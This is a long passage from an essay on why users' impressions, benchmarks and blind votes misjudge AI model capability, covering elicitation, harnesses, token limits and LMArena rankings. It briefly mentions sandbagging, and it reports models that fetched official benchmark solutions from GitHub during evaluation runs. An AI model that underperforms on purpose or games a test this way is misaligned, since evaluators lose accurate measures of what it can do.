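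In ordinary life, a launch announcement sets expectations as the introductory page did. It can raise people's opinion of a model and also lead to disappointment. People who had read the inflated description still thought more highly of the model afterwards, but their opinion had fallen during use. Someone who reports being disappointed by a heavily advertised model may be comparing it with the advertisement rather than with the previous model.

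A model's label may affect how satisfied people are with it, even when they chose the model themselves. Klesel and Messer (2026), in *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?*, offered people a choice between a model with five stars for performance and one with three. Both were secretly GPT-4o mini. The main comparison covered 173 people who had also seen energy ratings, which favoured the three-star model. Those who chose the three-star model were less satisfied than those who chose the five-star one, with a median score of 5.33 against 6.00, and thought its answers were worse. But people who care about energy use may rate things differently from others, so the labels may not explain the whole difference.

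Expectations can also rise gradually as people get used to better models. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied about 1.26 million votes on the blind comparison site Chatbot Arena (later LM Arena), using only pairs of models whose versions were fixed. Between May 2023 and August 2024, the share of votes saying that both answers were bad rose by 1.71 percentage points a month for the same pair. Such votes averaged 17.1% of the total over the whole period.

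The same voters became harsher over time, and later newcomers were harsher on their first vote than earlier ones. The increase remained when Chen and colleagues controlled for the subject, language and difficulty of the prompts. They did not have the prompts' text, so they could not rule out every change in what people asked. Still, this is good evidence that people can come to see an unchanged model as worse, even when they don't know its name.

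### After an impressive first day

Luck and expectation combine in regression to the mean, the tendency for an extreme result to be followed by a more ordinary one. An unusually good result normally involves some good luck, which is unlikely to be as good the next time. *Implementation Science Workshop*, an article about medical care, gives the example of an athlete who starts the season well enough to appear on a magazine cover, then plays less well in the next few games.

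This could happen with the model that succeeds on 80% of tasks. If a million people each try it on ten tasks, about 107,000 will get ten successes. They are probably the people most likely to post an excited review. On ten new tasks the next day, they will average eight successes, and 89% of them will get a lower score than before. About 96,000 people could then honestly say that the model was perfect at launch and has since got worse.

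Regression to the mean can make a new model look better than the old one. *The need to control for regression to the mean* points out that people usually seek treatment when their symptoms are at their worst, so many would improve without it. Users may likewise be most inclined to try a new model just after a bad day with the old one. If the next day goes better, they will credit the new model, although the old one would probably have done better too. Using both models on the second day would guard against this mistake.

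### When many reports are better than one

Supporters of hands-on impressions can reply that many users can combine their results. If thirty-five people try each model ten times, they have 350 tries per model, about the number calculated as necessary to detect a ten-point improvement. But they would have to share all their results, including the dull ones.

Even a simple count of opinions can identify the better model. In the example with success rates of 60% and 70%, about 71% of the users who saw any difference would favour the better model. With 50 independent users, the better model would almost certainly get more support.

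Similarly, when Chatbot Arena voters chose between two models with clearly different ratings, they picked the stronger one about two-thirds of the time. A single vote was therefore a poor guide, but the stronger model's share of these votes held steady from January to mid-August 2024, even as voters became harder to satisfy.

Complaints can also be informative if someone knows how many to expect. If a million users each try ten tasks with a model that succeeds 80% of the time, about 33,000 of them will see five or fewer successes. If the success rate falls to 70%, that number rises to about 150,000. Thousands of complaints on their own aren't evidence of a decline, but a sudden fourfold increase might be, unless something else had made people more likely to complain. Performance trackers that run the same tasks every day provide a baseline more directly.

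The accuracy of pooled impressions depends on people making up their own minds. In the classic example, the scientist Francis Galton collected guesses of an ox's weight at a country fair. According to *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence*, the median of 784 independent guesses was more accurate than any one of them. *Self-serving incentives impair collective decisions by increasing conformity* explains that people's errors cancel out if their guesses are independent and fall evenly on both sides of the truth.

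Online reports often fail the first condition. People judging an AI model may herd, which means following other people's choices instead of their own information. *A normative theory of luck* notes that people may do this because they think others know more or because they feel uncomfortable disagreeing. The Interconnects writer and Luu's contacts, for example, relied partly on other people's impressions.

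A single early vote can influence later ones. *A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media* describes an experiment by Muchnik and colleagues on a website similar to Reddit. They studied more than 100,000 new comments and randomly gave some of them an extra upvote or downvote. Comments given an upvote were more likely to get further upvotes. Those given a downvote attracted more downvotes, but other users also upvoted them more, which roughly cancelled the effect. If votes on posts about AI models follow the same pattern, early praise will spread more easily than early criticism, but nobody has shown that they do.

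If people copy each other's impressions even a little, a large number of reports can carry only as much information as a few. Suppose the errors in any two reports have a correlation of 0.1, where 0 means they are unrelated and 1 means they always match. Then *n* reports contain as much information as *n* / [1 + 0.1 × (*n* − 1)] independent ones. A thousand reports are worth about ten, and further reports of the same kind add almost nothing. The 0.1 is only illustrative, but it shows why the number of people who agree about a model can be very misleading.

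Influence can help, since people sometimes copy someone who is right. In *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people and found that the effect of influence on a group's accuracy depended partly on how people's first estimates were distributed. With a new model, though, readers usually can't tell which early reviewers tested it carefully.

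Early users of a model can also all review it too generously, even if they write their reviews independently. Most of them have seen the same announcement and published scores, and the experiment by Morabito and colleagues suggests that such information shifts what people think of a model after using it.

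## The case that impressions and scores both understate what a model can do

A model's chance of succeeding at a task depends on how someone words the request, what tools the model has and how long it may work, but the sceptics' calculations treat that chance as fixed. People who hold a third view think that casual users and professional testers both usually leave some of a model's ability unused. If so, a disappointing session and a low test score are both weak evidence that a model can't do something.

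### Why a failure proves less than a success

Gwern Branwen, a writer who experimented at length with OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020, argued that a model's answers can show that it knows something but not that it doesn't, because a different prompt might have worked where one failed.

Even repeated failures prove surprisingly little. If a model solves a task with probability *p* on each try, and the tries are independent, it fails *n* times in a row with probability

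(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If a model solves a task 10% of the time, the chance that it fails five times in a row is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so most people who try five times will see only failures. It would take 29 tries to bring that chance below 5%. By the same standard, someone who has seen five straight failures cannot rule out a true success rate as high as 45%.

More tries help only if the answers vary. A comment on the post *Replicating the replication crisis with GPT-3?* described how GPT-3 would give the same wrong answer every time at a temperature of zero, a setting that makes the model always choose the most likely next piece of text, even on a question it could almost always get right with other settings. A bad prompt can cause a similar problem, because the chance of a correct answer may be close to zero with one wording and close to 100% with another.

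### GPT-3 and the nonsense questions

OpenAI had trained GPT-3 only to continue text, so people had to show it example questions and answers before asking their own. Lacker (2020), in *Giving GPT-3 a Turing Test*, used five sensible examples that OpenAI had suggested. GPT-3 then answered many factual questions correctly, but it also answered that the sun has one eye, that there are three bonks in a quoit and that James I was president of the United States in 1620.

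Critics often cited these answers as proof that GPT-3 was stupid. But Lacker himself had warned that the model's behaviour could change drastically with the prompt, and had linked to people who had already got better results. One of them, Nick Cammarata of OpenAI, had added an introduction to the prompt that described a conversation with a brilliant AI, which answered normal questions and replied "yo be real" to nonsense. With that introduction and two nonsense questions as examples, GPT-3 began to reject nonsense.

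Cammarata had not tried many prompts and thought he might have been lucky. Sabeti (2020), in *Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense*, tested the idea on more questions, with more examples in the prompt. GPT-3 rejected 14 of 15 nonsense questions and accepted 29 of 36 sensible ones. The nonsense question it accepted was about the volume of a square, which might fool some people too. Five of the seven sensible questions it rejected had answers it could not have known, such as Google co-founder Larry Page's password.

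The test had some problems that these numbers don't show. GPT-3 at first dismissed a question about how a hard drive works. Sabeti noticed that both examples beginning with "how" were nonsense, added two sensible ones and counted the corrected answer among the 29. GPT-3 also rejected some sensible questions that resembled the nonsense examples, including one about why Hawaii has so many rainbows. In 2022, the computer scientist Ernest Davis tried a similar prompt that also allowed the answer "I don't know". GPT-3 gave that answer to many easy questions and sometimes dismissed meaningful ones as nonsense.

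With the new prompt, GPT-3 rejected 93% of the nonsense questions but only 19% of the sensible ones. It was not just rejecting more questions of every kind, so it could tell the two apart to some extent, and Lacker's prompt had hidden this. How well it could do so is less clear, because it was partly reacting to the wording of the examples.

*Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 Nonsense* describes a similar episode in 2022. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter published another set of GPT-3's replies to nonsense, and someone responded with a one-line prompt.

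### Techniques that raise performance

A better prompt is only one form of elicitation. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) reviewed the techniques available at the time and compared them by how much more training computation would have been needed to improve the score by the same amount. A technique that matched the effect of using five times as much training computation had a "compute-equivalent gain" of 5.

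Most of the techniques measured had a gain of more than 5. Asking a model to reason step by step had a gain of more than 9 on many tests, and including a few solved examples in the prompt had a gain of more than 26 on one set of language tests. For maths problems, generating 100 solutions and submitting the one that a checking model rated highest also had a gain of more than 26, but it made each answer about 200 times as expensive. A small model that had learned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools beat GPT-3, which was trained with 20 times as much computation, on questions about facts, maths and dates.

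The largest gain came from further training. OpenAI trained InstructGPT on examples of people following instructions and on human preferences. This improved its ability to follow instructions as much as increasing the original training compute more than 3,900-fold would have, but it didn't improve performance on many other language tests. Such training typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

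Davidson and colleagues took all their data from other people's papers and had little confidence in any single estimate. Their figures are also old. Companies have since built many of these techniques into their models, so users today often get step-by-step reasoning without asking for it. Recent research has concentrated on harnesses, token budgets and repeated attempts. It mostly assumes that the model is not sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming. If it were, the gap between what it shows and what it can do could be much larger.

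### How much does the harness matter?

Some reported scores for the same model differ greatly depending on the elicitation or harness. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) cites a study in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33% of the SWE-bench Verified coding tasks with little elicitation and 62.2% with more. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on the harder SWE-bench Pro in a standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code.

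Starace's own experiment tested five models in three harnesses on research and file-handling tasks from GAIA, a test for general assistants. On the harder tasks, Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy varied between harnesses by 28 percentage points if attempts affected by a software fault are excluded, and by 14 points if they count as failures. The harnesses also had somewhat different tools, so their design may not explain the whole difference.

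Among mature harnesses for programming, the differences are usually smaller. METR often hears that its simple harnesses must put models at a disadvantage, so it compared them with the companies' own products. In *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), Opus 4.5 did about equally well in Claude Code and in METR's basic harness. GPT-5 did slightly worse in Codex than in METR's harness, but the difference was not statistically significant. METR noted that people usually supervise Claude Code and Codex as they work. In its tests the models worked alone, and GPT-5 sometimes ended a run in Codex by offering further help, though there was no user to reply.

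In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran seven models in three coding harnesses, then reran many of the combinations unchanged, a check that most comparisons lack. On 45 hard tasks, switching harnesses typically changed 13% of the outcomes, and so did rerunning the same harness. On a larger set of tasks, the data ruled out a difference between harnesses of more than five points in eight of twelve comparisons.

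There were exceptions. With one model, the OpenCode harness scored 8 to 9 points lower than the others, apparently because it did not let the model continue answers that had reached a length limit. With another model, it scored 14 points higher than another harness. A programmer who switches harnesses will therefore usually see little change in how many tasks a model completes, but may occasionally see a large one.

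The programmer might notice the difference in token use sooner. Vats and Golev (2026) found in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* that harnesses differed by at most 8 points in success rate but by up to 40 times in tokens per solved task. On a plan with usage limits, a model in a wasteful harness might seem much less useful even if it could do the same work.

### More time and more attempts

A model reads and writes more tokens the longer it works, and testers usually limit the total. At the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of these limits in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI far more tokens than most evaluations allow and let them submit answers repeatedly. They told the models whether each answer was right in half of the runs, and only acknowledged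 each submission in the rest.

The table shows the average gains in percentage points. The first column compares the larger token limit with the usual one (or the top of the usual range), and the others compare the first answer with the best result after repeated answers. Repeated answers use up tokens, so the gains overlap and can't be added together.

| Test | Larger token limit | Repeated answers, no feedback | Repeated answers, told right or wrong |
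|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 11.9 | 9.3 | 25.2 |
| FrontierMath | 11.7 | 5.3 | 7.5 |
| TerminalBench | 1.3 | 8.4 | 12.4 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 0.3 | 12.7 | 16.0 |
| HealthBench | 0.3 | 12.7 | 15.7 |

Low limits are evidently a serious problem for some tests but hardly matter for others. On the two software tests, TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro, the usual limits were high enough to show most of what the models could do. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, every model stopped improving within the usual limit. The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems and varied widely between models.

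Token limits have an especially strong effect on hacking tasks. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates models' time horizons on these tasks. A time horizon is the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the leading models' horizon from about two hours to about 14. Longer tasks need more tokens, so a low limit cuts off the hardest ones first.

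In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported that models solved about 8% of its tasks only when the token limit rose from 10 million to 50 million. A run with the higher limit cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. A determined user could afford that for one important task, but few people would spend that much to form a first impression.

On METR's software tasks, however, raising Opus 4.5's limit in Claude Code from 8 million tokens to 32 million barely changed the measured time horizon. AISI thinks extra time helps most when a model can check its own work, for example by running code or trying an attack. But METR's tasks also involve running code, so that can't be the whole explanation.

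### Measuring the model or the person testing it

If more elicitation always raised the estimate of a model's ability, nobody could show that a model lacked an ability. Part of the increase comes from how results are counted. Someone who tries many prompts and reports the best result cannot get a lower figure by trying one more. McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as solved from the first correct answer onwards, so their scores could never fall. The scores could still stay level, and on HealthBench a higher token limit made almost no difference. A result like that can support the claim that a model has reached its limit, at least with the methods tried.

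A higher token limit gives the model no information about the answer, so any resulting gain mostly reflects the model's own ability. In AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, and the person running the model needed no special skill.

Telling a model whether its answer is right is more questionable. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated attempts added 25.2 points with this feedback and 9.3 without it, so much of the improvement depended on a tester who already knew the answers, and a user who asks a hard question usually doesn't know the answer. The feedback is reasonable in programming if the model could get it by running tests itself.

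Even the 9.3 points may overstate what a user would gain. McFadyen and colleagues gave credit if any submitted answer was right, but a user who received all the answers would still have to pick the right one. When they counted only the first or the last answer in runs without feedback, success rates fell on most of the tests. On HealthBench, models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

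A tester can also fit the method to the questions. Sabeti openly did this after the hard-drive question, and the proper check would have been to try the method on new questions. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues found that a harness designed for a particular benchmark could sometimes match a general one's accuracy at about a hundredth of the cost, but they warned that such harnesses might not work as well on other tasks.

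Luck can produce a similar improvement. Liu and Han report that scores from ten runs of the same setup on SWE-bench Verified can differ by up to 6 points. Someone who tries ten harnesses and reports the best score may gain several points without eliciting any more capability. In the AISI experiments, McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as within a model's reach only if the model solved it in at least two separate runs, so that a single lucky success would not count.

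Some successes show a different ability from the one the tester had in mind. Liu and Han found that DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the official solution from GitHub in 71% of their attempts during early runs with internet access. Finding it took some skill, but these attempts were poor evidence that the models could fix the bug themselves. Liu and Han discarded the runs and cut off internet access.

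Poor elicitation can distort results just as much. Liu and Han mention a harness that scored 19.1% with minimal software connecting it to a benchmark and 73.4% with the full version. The lower score mostly reflected the quality of the connection. Users' impressions are distorted in the same way when they judge a model by a broken plug-in or a file it could not open.

### When the gap changes between models

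A constant elicitation gap, like a constantly inflated score, would not distort comparisons between models. Let *C* be a model's success rate after careful elicitation, *S* the rate it shows in ordinary use and *G* the gap, so that *S* = *C* − *G*. The improvement from one model to the next is then

change in *S* = change in *C* − change in *G*.

Suppose an old model succeeds on 30% of tasks in ordinary use and 60% with careful elicitation, while its successor succeeds on 60% and 65%. Users will see a 30-point improvement, although capability rose by only five points. The other 25 points came from a smaller gap between ordinary use and careful elicitation, perhaps because the new model understands casual requests better. Users who reported a 30-point jump in capability would be overestimating it, though the new model would be far more useful to them.

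A weak harness may exaggerate the improvement from one model to the next. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of research on harnesses, gives scores for GPT-4o ranging from 23.2% in a harness called SWE-agent to 38.8% in the best one. Scores for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 ranged only from 73.2%, in a version of SWE-agent, to 77.6%. The improvement from GPT-4o to Opus is therefore 50 points with SWE-agent and 38.8 points if each model uses its best harness. The improvement is large either way, but it looks about 11 points larger with the weaker harness. The scores come from different teams and mix two versions of Opus, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

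The gap between what a model shows and what it can do can also grow from one model to the next, hiding part of the improvement. AISI found that newer models gained more from extra tokens than older ones did. For models released over the past year, the upward trend in time horizon on hacking tasks was about 60% steeper with a limit of 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. People who used the models only for short tasks could therefore have missed much of the progress.

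Gaps don't always shrink as models improve, so observers can't discount every apparent jump on that basis. Starace expected the most capable models to depend less on their harness, but Opus 4.7 was among the most dependent. *Harness-Bench* (2026) put ten models in seven harnesses and found that stronger models varied less between harnesses on one measure of success (a correlation of −0.73), but there was almost no such pattern when only fully correct results counted (+0.16).

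The choice of harness may affect a model and its direct replacement differently. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested whether models followed a bank's conduct rules, and found that the harness had a significant effect on DeepSeek V4 Flash but no detectable effect on V4.1 Flash. The evidence that the two models really differed in this way was only suggestive. If they did, V4.1 Flash would have seemed a bigger improvement in some harnesses than in others.

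When someone reports that a new model can do what the old one couldn't, a success is good evidence that the new model can do the task. The evidence that the old model couldn't is weaker because it rests on failures, often from a single try months earlier with a worse harness and a lower token limit. To compare the two fairly, the user has to rerun the old model several times with the same tools and token limit as the new one.

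## Whether people can tell models apart when the names are hidden

A user who runs an old model alongside a new one knows which is which, and their expectations can affect how they judge the answers. A blind comparison prevents this by hiding the models' names until the judge has chosen. In most blind comparisons, judges choose the answer they prefer and aren't asked whether they can recognise the model. An even split can therefore mean that nobody noticed a difference, or that everyone noticed one but they were evenly divided over which model's answers they preferred.

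### Two informal tests

When OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, Karpathy invited people on X to compare it with an older model. He posted both models' answers to five humorous prompts and hid the names. TBPN Digest's *GPT-4.5 reviewed* (2025) called the older model GPT-4, but Willison's *Initial impressions of GPT-4.5* identified it as GPT-4o.

Voters preferred GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 in four of the five rounds of Andrej Karpathy's blind poll. GPT-4.5 got 56%, 43% and 35% of the votes in the first three, according to Blockchain News' *Comparative Analysis of User Preferences Between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5*. Karpathy preferred GPT-4.5 every time and attributed the disagreement to "high taste", but he presumably knew which model wrote each answer.

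Every voter judged the same five pairs of answers. With enough votes, the poll could measure very accurately which of those answers people liked and still reveal little about the models. Even if people preferred GPT-4.5's answers to 60% of such prompts, it would lose at least four of five rounds about 9% of the time. The voters were also just the people who happened to see Karpathy's posts, and a poll about jokes can't show which model is better at mathematics.

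One commenter on the post *On GPT-4.5* thought the most notable thing about the paired answers was how similar and how bad they were. The commenter recalled that people had easily found examples of obviously new behaviour with GPT-3 and GPT-4.

Other comparisons favoured GPT-4.5. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-4.5* reported that its human testers preferred the model to GPT-4o on 57% to 63% of queries, depending on the type of query. OpenAI had an interest in that result, but Neowin's *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 dominates multiple categories on Chatbot Arena* reported that the model also soon led several categories on that public voting site.

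The second test came after OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025. Many users complained angrily that the new model was cold and robotic, and OpenAI brought GPT-4o back a day later. An anonymous developer then built a website where people could compare the two blind over 5, 10 or 20 rounds. VentureBeat's *This website lets you blind test GPT-5 vs GPT-4o* reported that a slight majority of people who posted their results had preferred GPT-5.

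VentureBeat gave no vote total, and people with surprising results may have been the most likely to post them. The developer told both models to give short answers without formatting, because otherwise it was "too easy to see which one is which", but this removed much of the expansive style that GPT-4o's admirers missed. The developer also used a version of GPT-5 that doesn't reason before answering, so the test left out an important part of what was new.

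Surge AI, a company that sells human evaluations, ran a more careful comparison. Its 490 paid raters held 850 conversations with the chat versions of GPT-4o and GPT-5, on topics such as venting and sensitive life advice. They preferred GPT-4o in 48% of conversations and GPT-5 in 43%, with no preference in the other 9%. If the raters had no real preference, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in eight, though Surge called the preference clear.

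The raters did notice differences in manner. They marked GPT-4o as at least somewhat sycophantic in 9% of cases and GPT-5 in 2%, but found GPT-5 more robotic. The people who complained in August were therefore right that the model's personality had changed, though wrong if they assumed that most people shared their preference. Surge left out science and advanced reasoning, so its results don't show which model was more capable.

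### How LMArena turns votes into ratings

LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena) runs blind comparisons on a far larger scale. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes how it works. A visitor types any question, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for one of them, a tie or "both are bad". The site then reveals the names. By January 2024, about 90,000 people had cast 240,000 votes.

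Simply counting wins would favour models that happened to face weak opponents. The site instead uses the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each AI model a single rating and assumes that the chance of one beating another depends only on the gap between their ratings. A program finds the set of ratings that best fits all the votes. If model A's rating is *d* points higher than model B's, the chance that a voter who picks a winner will pick A is

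*P* = 1 / [1 + 10^(−*d*/400)].

For a gap of 80 points, 10^(−80/400) is 0.63, so *P* is 1 / 1.63, or about 61%. Someone who compared the two models once would have about a 39% chance of preferring the lower-rated one. A gap of 400 points means odds of ten to one. OpenAI's testers preferred GPT-4.5 to GPT-4o at a rate that would correspond to a gap of roughly 50 to 95 points.

Ranks can exaggerate small differences, because when many models have similar ratings, a few points can move one several places. Chiang and colleagues expected most voters to be AI hobbyists and researchers, so the ratings reflect those people's tastes and the questions they ask.

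### Length, formatting and tone

Voters can still see how a model writes when its name is hidden. LMSYS, the group that ran the site, wanted to know why the small GPT-4o-mini ranked so high and Claude so low when users' experience suggested otherwise. Its *Does style matter?* (August 2024) introduced a method called style control to find out.

Style control adds four variables to the Bradley–Terry calculation: the differences between the two answers in length and in number of headings, lists and pieces of bold text. LMSYS divides each difference by the two answers' combined total for that feature, so a 20-token gap counts for much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens (20/60, or 0.33) than between answers of 500 and 520 (20/1,020, or 0.02). The calculation then estimates how much each feature sways voters and produces a rating adjusted for style.

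Length mattered most, with a coefficient of 0.249, compared with 0.031 or less for lists, headings and bold text. One extra unit of length on LMSYS's normalised scale would turn an even contest into a 56% win rate, equivalent to about 43 rating points. The table shows how the adjustment changed some models' ranks.

| Model | Original rank | Rank with style control |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 |
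| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 10 |

These changes lend some support to the users who had thought Claude was better than its rank. Their hands-on impressions may have been a better guide in this case than hundreds of thousands of blind votes. But LMSYS did not run an experiment that varied the style of answers. A longer answer might contain the reasoning that makes it correct, so adjusting for length could remove some real quality along with the padding.

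Tone has a smaller effect. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, Chen, Chiang and colleagues used a language model to label the tone of answers in LMArena's data. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, but some of that advantage may come from the models that tend to write them rather than from the tone itself. When the researchers also controlled for length and formatting, no tone had a coefficient larger than 0.043, compared with 0.238 for length. The number of emojis made almost no difference.

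Style can outweigh accuracy. *Style Over Substance* (2025) found that judges gave lower ratings to answers that were too short or ungrammatical than to answers with factual errors.

### The two versions of Llama 4 Maverick

When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, the version it had entered on LMArena, a chat-tuned variant of the released Maverick model, ranked second. Meta's announcement called it an "experimental chat version" and gave its score as 1417, but Willison, in *Initial impressions of Llama 4*, at first missed the phrase.

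Many people who tried the released models were unimpressed. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reported that several testers had noticed large differences between Maverick's performance on LMArena and elsewhere, even with Meta's recommended instructions. In *Llama Does Not Look Good 4 Anything*, Mowshowitz wrote that the released models did not seem to be any good. The experimental version had critics too. FastML's *Llama 4 smells bad* called it "yappy" and criticized it for using family reunions to explain a technical part of language models. Interconnects' *Llama 4* argued that its juvenile character was damaging the reputation of the whole release.

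These people knew they were judging Llama 4, and some may have used faulty installations. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, blamed the uneven quality on services that had not yet set up the models properly. But when LMArena added the released version of Maverick, it ranked 32nd. Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* noted that it placed below GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, most of which had been out for some time.

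LMArena also published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's comparisons, which showed long, heavily formatted answers with frequent emojis. LMArena said Meta should have made clear that it had customised this version to appeal to voters (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, later said it had been "relatively easy" to tune a version of Maverick that could rank near the top (quoted in Willison, 2025). Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, admitted that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*.

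Other tests of the released Maverick gave mixed results. Artificial Analysis ranked it about level with GPT-4o and ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on its index. But on a test of understanding long stories, Maverick scored 28.1% with 120,000 tokens of text, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 90.6%. The disappointed users were right that the released model did not deserve second place, but the harshest of them probably overstated how bad it was.

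The episode comes close to an experiment on how far post-training can move blind votes, since both entries were versions of Maverick. Style control lowered the experimental version only from second place to fifth, so length and formatting explain only part of the gap. Voters may also have liked its tone, which LMSYS's method did not measure. Chen, Chiang and colleagues found that the experimental version fell in the rankings when they also adjusted for tone and emojis. Meta's tuning may also have improved the substance of some answers.

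### Private testing on the leaderboard

LMArena let companies test unreleased models on its site and published scores only for models that became public. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) counted 27 private Meta models on the site in the run-up to Llama 4. Most of the paper's lead researchers worked at Cohere, whose own models compete on the site.

Singh and colleagues argued that this lets a company benefit from luck, because the highest of many measured ratings will tend to be too high. To demonstrate this, they entered two identical copies of a model. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models scoring between them.

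LMArena objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the scores did not really differ because their margins of error overlapped. That is true, and a 17-point gap would mean a win rate of only 52%. But the objection doesn't answer the complaint, because a company allowed to keep the higher score would still have gained four places by chance.

The two sides also disagree about how much a company could gain by testing multiple variants. Singh and colleagues say in one place that their simulation showed a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 variants, and in another they give about 50 points from 20. LMArena replied that the result depended on how much variation the researchers assumed. It put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said this would disappear as new votes came in. According to its technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, LMArena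 had simulated identical submissions.

LMArena's figure is the more convincing estimate of pure luck. But real variants differ, and a company that tests 27 of them can also learn what voters like. New votes won't remove that advantage, because voters do prefer the chosen variant. LMArena considers this a benefit because it helps companies find their best models. That is true if the aim is to please the site's voters, but the Llama 4 episode shows why a higher rating need not mean greater capability. Willison was disappointed that LMArena's first public response did not address how companies could pick the best of many private scores.

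Companies can also learn from the questions that people ask on the site. Singh and colleagues increased the share of LMArena data in a model's fine-tuning mix from zero to 70%. The model's win rate on ArenaHard, a benchmark built from similar questions, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena pointed out that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and uses a language model as its judge, so the result may not apply to human votes.

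In response to the paper, LMArena promised to make clear that any company may test several variants. If a company tests more than ten variants at once, LMArena will mark the released model's score as provisional until the model has 2,000 new votes.

### Models that copied ChatGPT

An older study shows more directly how people can mistake style for capability. In early 2023, developers were training small open models on ChatGPT's answers, and some said these models were nearly as good as ChatGPT. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues built such models from GPT-2 and Meta's LLaMA for *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023).

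About 70 crowd workers compared imitation models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which model wrote which answer. They rated about 70% of the best imitation model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. The researchers were at first surprised by how good the imitation models' answers seemed.

Scores on benchmarks of knowledge, coding and problem solving improved little or not at all. On Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, the larger LLaMA model scored 20 before the training and 15 after it, while ChatGPT scored 31. The model had learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the original LLaMA did so 13% of the time and the imitation model 81%. The share of answers with an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. In one example, the imitation model explained a machine-learning method in the same confident, orderly way as ChatGPT, but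 its explanation was completely wrong.

The raters did notice some differences in capability. They gave higher ratings to imitations built on larger models, and those imitations also did better on the benchmarks. But the raters had no special expertise, and Gudibande and colleagues had left out coding questions because crowd workers couldn't judge them reliably.

Training of this kind can also improve a model's real ability. When the researchers trained the same LLaMA model on ChatGPT's answers to factual questions like those in the test, its score rose from 20 to 27. When a model sounds like a better one, people therefore need to check its answers to find out whether it has gained any real ability.

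### Which differences survive

People can still see large improvements when the names are hidden. Chen and colleagues, who found that voters were becoming harder to please, also calculated that the average rating of models on Chatbot Arena rose by 245 points between May 2023 and August 2024. Voters would be expected to prefer a typical model from the end of that period to one from the start about 78% of the time. Better style may account for some of the rise, but Gudibande and colleagues' imitation models show that style alone does not make a model good at mathematics or code, which many voters asked about.

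Even a large difference in capability can be hard to detect if the questions are too easy. Chiang and colleagues compared GPT-4 with Llama-2-70B on 30 prompts from each of several subjects, with another version of GPT-4 as the judge. GPT-4 won 97% of the time on Python game programming but only 53% on film recommendations.

Voters also miss factual errors when they don't check the answers. Chiang and colleagues asked two graduate students to recheck 160 of the site's comparisons without seeing the models' names, spending several minutes on the facts in each. The site's users had preferred GPT-4 Turbo to a small Llama model 81% of the time, while the students preferred it 87% and 89% of the time. The users had identified the better model but underestimated its lead, mostly because they made mistakes or overlooked factual errors.

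Some abilities hardly come up in a chat. Conversations on Chatbot Arena averaged only 1.3 turns, which is too short to show whether a model can work on a large project for hours. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025), which describes a similar voting system, ranked GPT-5's chat version first in September 2025. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Insights* reports a surprisingly different result for the main version of GPT-5, which OpenAI had optimised for coding and for use by other software.

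Hiding the names removes the influence of reputation and advertising, but voters can still confuse differences in manner with differences in capability. Small gains between successive models are much harder to notice, as are gains in accuracy when nobody checks the answers. A strong preference for a new model in a blind comparison is good evidence of a jump if the tasks are hard and users can verify the results. The new model may still be far more capable if users are evenly split over short, casual answers.

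## Whether ChatGPT was a jump in capability over GPT-3

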